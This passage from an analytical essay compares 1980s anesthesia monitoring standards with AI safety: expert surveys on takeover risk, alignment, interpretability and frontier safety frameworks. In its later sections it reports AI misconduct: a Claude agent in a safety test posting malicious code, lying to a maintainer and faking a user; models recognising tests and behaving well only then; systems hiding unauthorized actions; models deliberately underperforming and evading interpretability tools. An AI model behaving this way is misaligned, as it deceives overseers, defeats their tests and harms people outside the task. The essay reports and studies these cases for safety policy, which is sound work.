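| What to monitor | How |
|---|---|
| The patient, generally | An anesthetist present throughout |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | A measurement at least every five minutes |
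| Electrical activity of the heart | A continuous ECG display |
| Breathing | Continuously, by at least one method, such as watching or feeling the breathing bag, listening to breath sounds, or measuring exhaled gas |
| Circulation | Continuously, by at least one method, such as feeling a pulse, listening to the heart, or using a pulse monitor |
| Connection to the ventilator | A device that sounds an alarm if any part of the circuit comes apart |
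| Oxygen in the breathing circuit | An analyser with a low-oxygen alarm |
| Temperature | A means of measuring it close at hand |

Two of the most common problems in Cooper's interviews, disconnected circuits and changes in gas flow, correspond closely to the two alarms, but nothing on the list corresponds to syringe errors. APSF Newsletter's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety* points out that in at least a third of the incidents Cooper's group studied, the anesthetist had been perfectly vigilant but had made some other mental error, which a monitor might not have prevented.

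Anesthesiologists disagreed about which instruments mattered, and the wording "at least one" left room for that disagreement. In *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring?*, Gravenstein (1986) looked for monitors that every American anesthetist would call essential, meaning they would cancel a routine operation without the monitor or an equivalent. The only one he found was a skilled person in the room. Some anesthetists insisted on an ECG and a blood pressure cuff. Others thought a stethoscope taped to the chest and an oximeter would work as well for a healthy young patient. Supporters of the stethoscope liked that it worked during a power cut and let one person hear both heart and lungs. Critics told of colleagues who had secretly clamped the tube to see how long the listener took to notice.

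Other groups chose different minimums. The Arizona society's guidelines of February 1985 called for any two of a blood pressure monitor, an ECG and a stethoscope. A consortium that included equipment manufacturers recommended measuring carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which required a machine. Gravenstein wrote that anyone who looked for scientific evidence in favour of one set over another would "search in vain". He expected the lists to spread anyway. Once an expert group had published one, critics would ask a doctor who ignored it whether the extra monitoring could have hurt. A doctor who admitted that it might help would already be partly persuaded to adopt it.

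The Harvard list was also easy to follow. A doctor could meet both requirements for continuous monitoring with one hand on the breathing bag and a finger on the pulse. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1986), in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, described the whole list as affordable and technically achievable in any setting. The burden in Learned Hand's inequality was therefore small, so doctors with very different estimates of the danger could all find the precautions worth taking.

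### Why they called them standards

The committee published "standards" rather than guidelines because it wanted to change what reluctant colleagues did, and it expected the malpractice courts to help. Eichhorn explains that a doctor who wilfully departed from a published standard and injured a patient would be a "guaranteed automatic loser" in court. He says no American medical body had previously published standards with detailed, minute-to-minute requirements.

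He overstates the law a little, since the patient would still have had to prove that the missing monitor caused the injury, but the incentive was real. Doctors usually avoid writing down anything a plaintiff's lawyer could use against them, and many anesthesiologists feared that lawyers would use written standards this way. Pierce reported in 2002 that this had not happened. A written minimum can also protect doctors, because those who met it can use the chart to prove it.

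Accounts of the opposition differ. Eichhorn and colleagues wrote in 1986 that they had expected resistance but not seen any. Pierce remembered "considerable debate" at Harvard and a long period in which most anesthesiologists opposed such rules. Both may be right, because Pierce described doctors' resentment at being told what to do, and hardly anyone seems to have argued against monitoring a patient's breathing. Hornbein (1987), in a summary of *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, added that independent-minded doctors had a reason to go along, since people trying to control costs might impose worse rules if the profession did not write its own.

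The standards also allowed exceptions. Several requirements applied only "where not clinically impractical", and the standards did not cover epidural pain relief in labour. Hornbein approved of the first exception but doubted the second. He noted that epidurals were left out for practical reasons and that nobody had comparable data on the risks, so some minimum standard seemed logical there too.

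### The national standards and the oximeter

Pierce had meanwhile persuaded the ASA to set up a committee on standards of care. Burton Epstein chaired it, and Eichhorn, its secretary, brought the Harvard list before it was published. The committee reviewed the literature and files from the Harvard insurer, the state of Washington and the ASA's own study of closed malpractice claims. It also decided to start with monitoring. On 21 October 1986 the ASA's House of Delegates passed the monitoring standards easily, although the sponsors had worried that ASA members would object to being given orders.

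The first standard required qualified anesthesia personnel to stay in the room throughout. Into the 1980s, some practitioners still left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched a drug. The second standard required them to evaluate the patient's oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature continually. To prevent later disputes, the committee defined "continual" as repeated regularly and frequently, and "continuous" as without interruption. Eichhorn says the aim was to end the habit of glancing up every five minutes, recording the numbers and returning to a crossword.

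The committee's hardest decision was whether to require two new machines, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph. A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows almost at once whether a breathing tube has gone into the windpipe or, by mistake, into the esophagus. Some members of the profession already thought that oximeters should be compulsory. Eichhorn (1987) explains in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* that the committee held back because the machines were expensive, it was not sure that they performed consistently, and manufacturers might not be able to supply enough of them. The 1986 standards therefore only "encouraged" both.

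Pierce predicted that by the end of 1988 there would be an oximeter for every operating room in the country. The ASA required continuous oximetry in 1989 and capnography some years later. In the tugboat case, Learned Hand had sided with the operators who carried radios while others still did not. The ASA, by contrast, waited until the profession had nearly finished buying oximeters. The delay made the rule easy to pass and fair to hospitals that could not get an oximeter in 1986, but it also meant that the rule probably did less to spread oximeters than the doctors who were already buying them.

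The rest of the list also required little change from most members. Eichhorn says that a majority of anesthesia professionals were already doing what the standards required, in their own way. Hornbein hoped most readers would respond that they had been doing these things for years, but he added that insurance records from around the country showed that even basic monitoring was missing in many of the accidents. The standards were aimed at the minority who did not routinely do these things, and at occasional lapses by everyone else.

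### Did the standards save lives?

Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, review Eichhorn's 1989 study of the Harvard records. Between 1976 and 1988 the hospitals anesthetized about a million patients who were healthy or had only mild illness, and 11 of them suffered a major accident due solely to anesthesia. Eight of the 11 accidents were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen. Only one accident happened after the standards took effect.

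The difference was not statistically significant. If the hospitals treated about the same number of patients each year, roughly a quarter of the patients came after the standards. Without any improvement, about three of the 11 accidents would be expected in that period, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in five. The comparison is weaker still because Harvard wrote the standards in response to a bad run of accidents, and accident rates tend to fall after a bad run even if nothing is done. Eichhorn was also judging the effect of rules he had helped to write. A later review covered more patients and found that catastrophic accidents had fallen more than fivefold, to nearly zero, but it was a simple before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the effect of the standards from that of other changes in those years.

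For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anesthesiologists reviewed 1,175 closed malpractice claims from 17 insurers and judged whether more monitoring would have prevented the harm. They concluded that oximetry and capnography together "could be expected" to help. But reviewers who already know that a patient ran out of oxygen will easily believe that an oxygen monitor would have saved him, and claims files do not include patients who did well without one.

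In the best experiment, researchers in Denmark randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not, during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed hypoxemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood, 19 times as often in patients with the oximeter, and gave them more oxygen in the recovery room. During operations, 12 patients in the oximeter group showed signs that the heart muscle was short of blood, compared with 26 in the other group. Yet 10 per cent of the oximeter patients had a complication after surgery, compared with 9.4 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The same number of patients died in hospital in each group, and the median stay was five days in both.

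These results suggest that most of the episodes the oximeter revealed were harmless. Patients without one presumably ran short of oxygen about as often without anyone noticing, and they did just as well. Still, 80 per cent of the doctors felt more secure with the oximeter, and 18 per cent said it had helped them avoid a serious event at least once.

Islam and Auerbach concluded that the benefit may be too small for any feasible study to detect. The Danish trial was certainly too small to detect an effect on the accidents that had worried Harvard. Those accidents happened to about one healthy patient in 91,000, so a trial of 20,802 such patients would probably include none. By the usual sample-size formula, showing that monitoring had halved the rate would take more than four million patients in each group. Sicker patients have more accidents, so a trial of them could be smaller, but it would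 still be too large for a hospital to organise. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, found only a few randomized trials 25 years after the ASA's requirement. They noted that all of them came from rich countries, and that an oximeter might do more good where anesthesia and nursing care are less thorough.

Eichhorn makes the same point about numbers to explain why nobody ran a trial of the standards. He adds that a control group without monitoring would have been unethical, and that no patient would have consented to join it. That objection holds only for a group with no monitoring at all. A trial could have compared the new list with ordinary care, and the Danes did withhold oximeters from half their patients, so his point about numbers is the stronger argument. Once the standards were in force, a trial was no longer possible in the United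 States, because no hospital there could leave out the required monitors to run one.

### Premiums as evidence

Eichhorn thinks the most convincing evidence that anesthesia became safer is the fall in malpractice premiums. Premiums for Harvard's anesthesiologists fell by 33 per cent in 1989 alone, and by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. They also fell in other parts of the country. He reasons that actuaries would not have lowered premiums unless they were seeing far fewer and less severe accidents.

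An insurer that misjudges risk loses money, as the boiler insurers did, so its prices deserve more weight than a doctor's impressions. But a malpractice premium depends on the claims an insurer expects to pay, and these depend only partly on accidents. Premiums in 1986 were falling from the peak of a crisis. An anesthesiologist with a complete record of a patient's oxygen and blood pressure is also easier to defend, so an insurer might pay less even if as many patients were harmed. Some of the discount may also have been a reward for signing up. In 1990 the ASA's leaders told members negotiating new policies that following the standards and using both machines might save them a good deal of money.

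When another malpractice crisis arrived around 2002, anesthesiology suffered less than many other specialties, according to Pierce. A general change in the insurance market would not explain that difference, so something had probably improved in anesthesia itself. It could have been the monitoring standards or anything else anesthesiologists had changed since the 1970s.

Much besides monitoring had changed in anesthesia. Higgins's *The changing profile of anesthetic practice* lists new drugs, new equipment and a better understanding of human error alongside the monitoring standards, and the APSF Newsletter (1999) describes fifty years of successive safety measures that lowered the risk. Some specialists thought that training and safer drugs had done at least as much as monitoring. One of them, Orkin, published an article directly before Eichhorn's in the same 1989 volume, and asked in its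 title whether practice standards were "the Midas touch or the emperor's new clothes". The timing of the fall in deaths gives the sceptics some support. A rough estimate from the 1970s put American deaths from general anesthesia at about 5,000 a year, and another from 1985, before the ASA had any monitoring standards, put them at about half that.

The death rate continued to fall afterwards. A recent estimate for healthy patients is one anesthetic death in 400,000, perhaps a tenth of the rate in the early 1980s. Monitoring probably accounts for some of the decline, though nobody can say how much, because many of the old accidents involved a patient who went without oxygen for minutes while nobody noticed, and an alarm makes that less likely. More alarms may also do some harm. In one study of intensive care units, an alarm went off every 37 minutes, and 72 per cent of the alarms gave staff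 no reason to change anything.

### What they had already agreed on

Anesthesiologists adopted a binding standard without proof that it worked, and while they still disagreed about which instruments were best. To that extent their case resembles the millers'. But they agreed on why patients were dying. By 1985 everyone in the field accepted that a patient who gets no oxygen for a few minutes will suffer brain damage, and Cooper's interviews and the insurers' files had shown how patients came to be deprived of it. The chloroform doctors had lacked both the physiology and the records. The Harvard committee was also asking for practices that most of its colleagues already followed. So the case is good evidence that a profession can adopt a standard without a trial, but much weaker evidence that it can do so while still arguing over what causes the harm.

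The ASA no longer works this way. Its committee now searches the literature exhaustively and puts any proposal through statistical review before publishing it as a "practice parameter." These are less binding than standards, although plaintiffs' lawyers arguably treat them as standards anyway. Eichhorn thinks the society is very unlikely to issue another detailed standard of care, partly because of the legal consequences. The largest trial of pulse oximetry did not show that it saved lives, so it might have had a hard time getting through the new process.

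## What AI safety researchers agree and disagree about

The anesthesiologists who wrote the monitoring standards could learn from records of real accidents. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing severe harm, and many of them most fear a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals nobody meant them to have and people would be unable to stop them. No such takeover has ever happened, so researchers have to estimate the danger by argument, and they disagree enormously about its size.

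### What researchers told the surveys

In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit of AI safety leaders asked attendees how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median was 25 per cent, and the middle half of answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent. Some of this spread comes from the question, which covered every cause and left "disempowerment" open to interpretation. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

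Critics objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook, recommended influential memos to them, and then polled them. One critic guessed that the invited circle did about 30 per cent of the thinking on the subject. Another named five groups outside that circle: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study safety as a social and political problem involving many AI systems, and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, but this doesn't address the complaint about who was invited.

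AI researchers in general give lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. On most versions of the question, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent, and 70 per cent wanted safety research to get more priority. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent, so enthusiasts cannot have produced the figure. That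 is a good answer to doubts about who responded, but a weaker answer to doubts about wording, because people who have barely thought about a subject are probably the most easily influenced by how a question is worded.

An open question produced very different results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a University College London survey that asked for the one thing that most worried respondents about AI. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, while 10.6 per cent named malicious use. Adding answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, safety in general and disempowerment raises the existential-risk figure to at most 12 per cent. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud.

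The London team reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts put it at 4 per cent. Of 99,516 invitations, the higher figure matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one matches the 4,260 whose answers the team used. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The paper came out in 2026, but respondents answered in June and July 2024. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

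Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lay behind the numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and people in the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. These are some of the average answers, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

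| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

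Field actually defined human-level AI more strictly, as systems better than the best human scientists at technical research. The groups barely differed over whether advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves, but they differed much more over whether people could switch them off anyway. However, safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of the sample, and all their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions.

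Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may help, but the lack of worry could also cause the lack of knowledge, because people who find a danger implausible seldom read about it.

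### How likely is a takeover?

Paul Christiano is among the most worried prominent researchers. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He called it "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview the same month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

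He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, companies will build superintelligence within a year. By superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything. He argues that training rewards such systems for scoring well, which a system can do without sharing its trainers' goals. He thinks people would have little chance of controlling or competing with such a system. In his view, a company that noticed trouble would also struggle to slow down, because its security is too weak to stop someone stealing the model or the methods behind it.

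He also gives an example, which the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. He says that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a real software project, then lied to the maintainer and created a fake user to press for the code's acceptance. This is evidence that a current model will deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to take over, because the agent was pursuing a challenge that someone had set it.

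The best case for a low estimate of the chance of AI takeover is that every step in the argument for it must hold. If there are four steps, a researcher who thinks each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before gets a 41 per cent chance of takeover, while one who thinks each is 50 per cent likely gets 6 per cent. Yet neither would call the other's view of any single step absurd. Sceptics also doubt particular steps. In Severin Field's survey, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 per cent that people could always turn them off. O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers regard AI as a "normal technology", which does harm mainly through what people do with it.

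Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, falls between these positions. In September 2026 Hubinger personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Other researchers have turned to the danger that a small group of people will use obedient AI to seize power. Of the 59 summit respondents, 43 wanted more effort on that problem. On average, the respondents leaned very slightly towards less effort on misaligned takeover, and nearly all of that lean came from those who expected human-level AI to arrive later. One critic suspected that some respondents were dividing a fixed budget, which would have forced them to choose less effort on something.

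### Is alignment working?

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Some summit attendees thought developers could solve alignment and had already substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by trial and reward. Even Christiano expects better grading and fewer loopholes in training to help for the next few generations of models.

Others at the summit thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones. Some of their evidence comes from the developers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions.

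Both sides can point to test results, but they disagree about what a good result means. Christiano said in Toronto that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Suppose an untrustworthy model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly whenever it doesn't. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it passes 90 per cent of them. A trustworthy model passes all of them, so it is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely to pass a given test. Frank Hamilton's tables showed that short legs were similarly weak evidence of careless surgery. If the untrustworthy model recognises only one test in ten, the trustworthy model is 10 times as likely to pass. Failing a test is informative in either case.

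### Could AI do the alignment research?

Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another.

The best argument for this plan is that if AI systems take over most research on making AI more capable, human safety researchers will fall behind, and only AI could keep up. A developer could also start with systems too weak to be dangerous and use each generation to help check the next. Combining approaches improves the odds that at least one works. Two independent methods that each have a 40 per cent chance of working would together have a 64 per cent chance, though methods that depend on the same models and graders will tend to fail together.

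Critics at the summit asked whether the plan to have AI do alignment research amounts to more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Someone has to judge the AI's research, and a system that has learned to please its graders may produce work that only looks convincing. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer, compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. How serious this problem is depends on whether alignment research is easier to check than to do. Mathematicians can verify proofs they could not have found, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a future system will behave safely.

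### Can anyone look inside?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, so that they don't have to rely on its behaviour. The field's most ambitious hope was to explain a network's mechanisms completely, which might have let a developer show that a model had no hidden goals. Two leading teams have moved away from that ambition. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later.

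The narrower work may matter more, for the reasons Lindsey gives. Developers have caught some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, tools that read a model's internal activity will have to catch more of the misbehaviour. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

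Many people doubt that such tools would work against a model that was trying to hide. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that 84 per cent of voters in a small web forum poll agreed that deceptive AIs would evade them. (CaML is a group that works on making AI compassionate towards all sentient beings.) A panel of 14 researchers was split almost evenly. One panellist thought that models would learn to evade the tools only if developers trained them hard against the tools or let them influence the training of their successors. Avoiding both practices may be a precaution that both camps could accept. The results are weak evidence about the field, because the paper's 15 polls drew 1,444 votes in total, fewer than a hundred each on average, and about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.

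### Whether to work at the companies

Many of the people who worry about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, work for them. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build more powerful AI threatens humanity's existence. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If the race itself is the danger, good safety work inside a racing company may just help it to keep racing.

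The argument for staying is that insiders have access that outsiders mostly lack. Lindsey's team can examine the internal activity of unreleased models and use the company's own records to investigate incidents. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 while saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He evidently thought he could do more good inside, although a board member has more power than most employees.

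The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that this disagreement depends on how hard people think the problems are. Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and who mainly wants a careful, well-run company. Someone who thinks they are much harder than that will see a grim outlook whoever runs the company.

### What they agree developers should do

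Researchers disagree widely about the danger, but they agree on many precautions. In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for *New Survey*, and 51 replied. All but one of the practices had majority support. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed with each of seven practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and red teaming (hiring people to attack the model). Only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 individual ratings were negative.

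The obvious objection is that the statements were too vague to disagree with. Respondents endorsed "appropriate" restrictions and a pause if a company detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but nearly all the disagreement in the field is about which restrictions are appropriate and which capabilities are dangerous enough. Sunstein's legislators agreed on a "margin of safety" in the same way. The statements also left out the burden of each precaution, which Learned Hand's inequality weighs against the reduction in risk, so experts were judging only whether a precaution would reduce the risk. One reviewer of the survey asked whether experts would still want red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product.

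*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) acknowledges that abstract wording probably raised agreement in its survey but calls this "a feature, not a bug", because others can fill in the details of whatever has broad support. That is a reasonable place to start, though some differences were already visible. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support for pausing when a model proves dangerous was 1.4 among company staff and 1.9 among everyone else. Average support for notifying a government before release was 0.5 among company staff and 1.5 among academics. With about 25 respondents from companies and 13 from universities, either gap could be due to chance.

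A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts which of 27 measures would work against four kinds of risk, including disruptions to critical sectors and biological weapons. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent thought that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70 to 86 per cent backed risk assessments before release, and 62 to 87 per cent backed outside audits. But respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw them. Only about six of the experts worked in industry. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of safety research and likewise put early warning and monitoring among the most promising.

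Agreement weakens once the questions become specific. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, collected answers from 166 experts in autumn 2024, out of 379 invited. They asked about capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or stop, and about red lines, levels that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. These are some average scores, again from −2 to 2:

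| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| A company that crosses a red line should pause | 1.27 |
| A company that exceeds a capability threshold should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 |
| If it cannot add adequate safeguards, it should pause | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should decide whether development pauses | 0.50 |
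| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause was among the most divisive of the 98. Respondents from private companies were also much less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that asking only about thresholds may have led respondents to assume that thresholds are a good idea.

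### Which disputes change what developers should do

Almost none of these disputes affects whether a developer should test its models and report what it finds. The summit estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Suppose that testing would prevent one takeover in 10,000, and that a takeover would kall all eight billion people. Testing would then save an expected 40,000 lives on the most optimistic respondent's estimate and 760,000 on the most pessimistic's, and either benefit would easily justify a few weeks' delay. This calculation gives no reason to test to someone who puts the risk at zero, but they may still want the tests because of malicious use, the most common worry in the London survey.

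AI safety researchers do have to agree on how to test, just as the three millers needed to agree on how to sweep. The Claude agent that deceived a maintainer was taking part in a safety test that reached a real project and real people.

The disputes matter much more for deciding where to set a threshold and what a company must do when a model crosses it. A long pause is expensive, like the millers' night watchman, so people who estimate the risk differently will disagree about when it is worth the cost. Progress in alignment also matters, because a developer with better safeguards can safely allow a more capable model. If an interpretability tool could reliably detect deception, a developer could use its readings to justify continuing past a threshold, but someone who expects models to evade the tool would want the developer to stop earlier.

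People's views on how hard alignment is, and whether AI can solve it, also affect whether they think any set of safeguards is enough. Someone who thinks no existing method can control a superintelligence would not accept a higher threshold or a better audit as a reason to build one. One summit respondent wanted a slowdown or moratorium treated as a priority of its own, and Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secret. People who disagree about this can still support the same tests. Summit attendees broadly agreed in their memos that current safety frameworks and evaluations were necessary but insufficient, so a researcher can call it careless to skip a test and still deny that passing it makes a model safe.

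## The safety practices AI developers share and the laws that adopt them

AI safety researchers can support the same tests while disagreeing about what a developer should do with the results, and frontier developers have had to decide that for themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and how it responds when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. California and the European Union have since written such frameworks into their rules, and New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

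### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, has a capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI sets it by identifying how a model could lead to severe harm, and then which ability would make that harm much more likely. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI measures this assistance against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

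Then the company tests the model. Developers ask biologists to write difficult questions, and some run uplift trials, in which one group of novices works on a task with the model and another without it. Say that 15 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 30 of 50 succeed with it. The model has doubled their success rate, but the threshold includes no figure for how much help is "meaningful", so someone at the company has to decide. The testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a weak test would make it look safer than it is.

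If OpenAI decides that the model is below the High threshold, this part of the framework does not prevent its release. If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI has to guard it against theft during development and cannot release it until safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release the model.

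OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reasoning behind the thresholds, but the company's leaders, who also have commercial reasons to release the model, can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) goes through much the same steps for weapons risks: possible routes to harm, test results, outside testing and safeguards. It also addresses whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly, which the developer must rule out before a low score is reassuring.

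### What twelve companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so. METR compared their texts and counted how many covered each of nine topics:

| Topic | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
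| Updating the framework | 12 |
| Protecting the model from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When to hold back a release | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| When to halt development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 covered all nine. But a framework could count as covering oversight if it only said the company intended to set some up, so these figures reflect what the companies chose to write about more than how strictly they bound themselves.

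The thresholds themselves are similar but not interchangeable. These are the levels of help with weapons at which five of the companies would act:

| Company | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it |
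| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft | A moderately skilled person, or an expert | Develop a known threat, or for the expert, a new one |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon |

A model that helped a student make a weapon but not use it would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's. Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. If a developer compared each new model with its rivals' current models, it might never find that the new one added much danger, even if all of them were dangerous.

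The companies agreed most about misuse, and eleven of the twelve covered biological or chemical weapons. They were least likely to include misalignment or loss of control in their frameworks, the risk that researchers disagree about most. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed it as a separate risk, though several others addressed it indirectly, for example through thresholds for models that can automate AI research.

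Nobody could penalise a company for breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google had promised there to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish such information. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release, but the public could not check the results.

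### How the promises became law

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and deployed it in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

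California's Senate Bill 53, known as SB 53, applies from 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many, and is stricter with "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act largely follows it. This comparison draws on Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for the companies' own staff:

| | EU Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
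|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must define measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached | Large developers must publish one and comply with it | Must be more detailed than in California |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators for each new model, with some exceptions | Developers must describe how they work with third parties | Broadly as in California |

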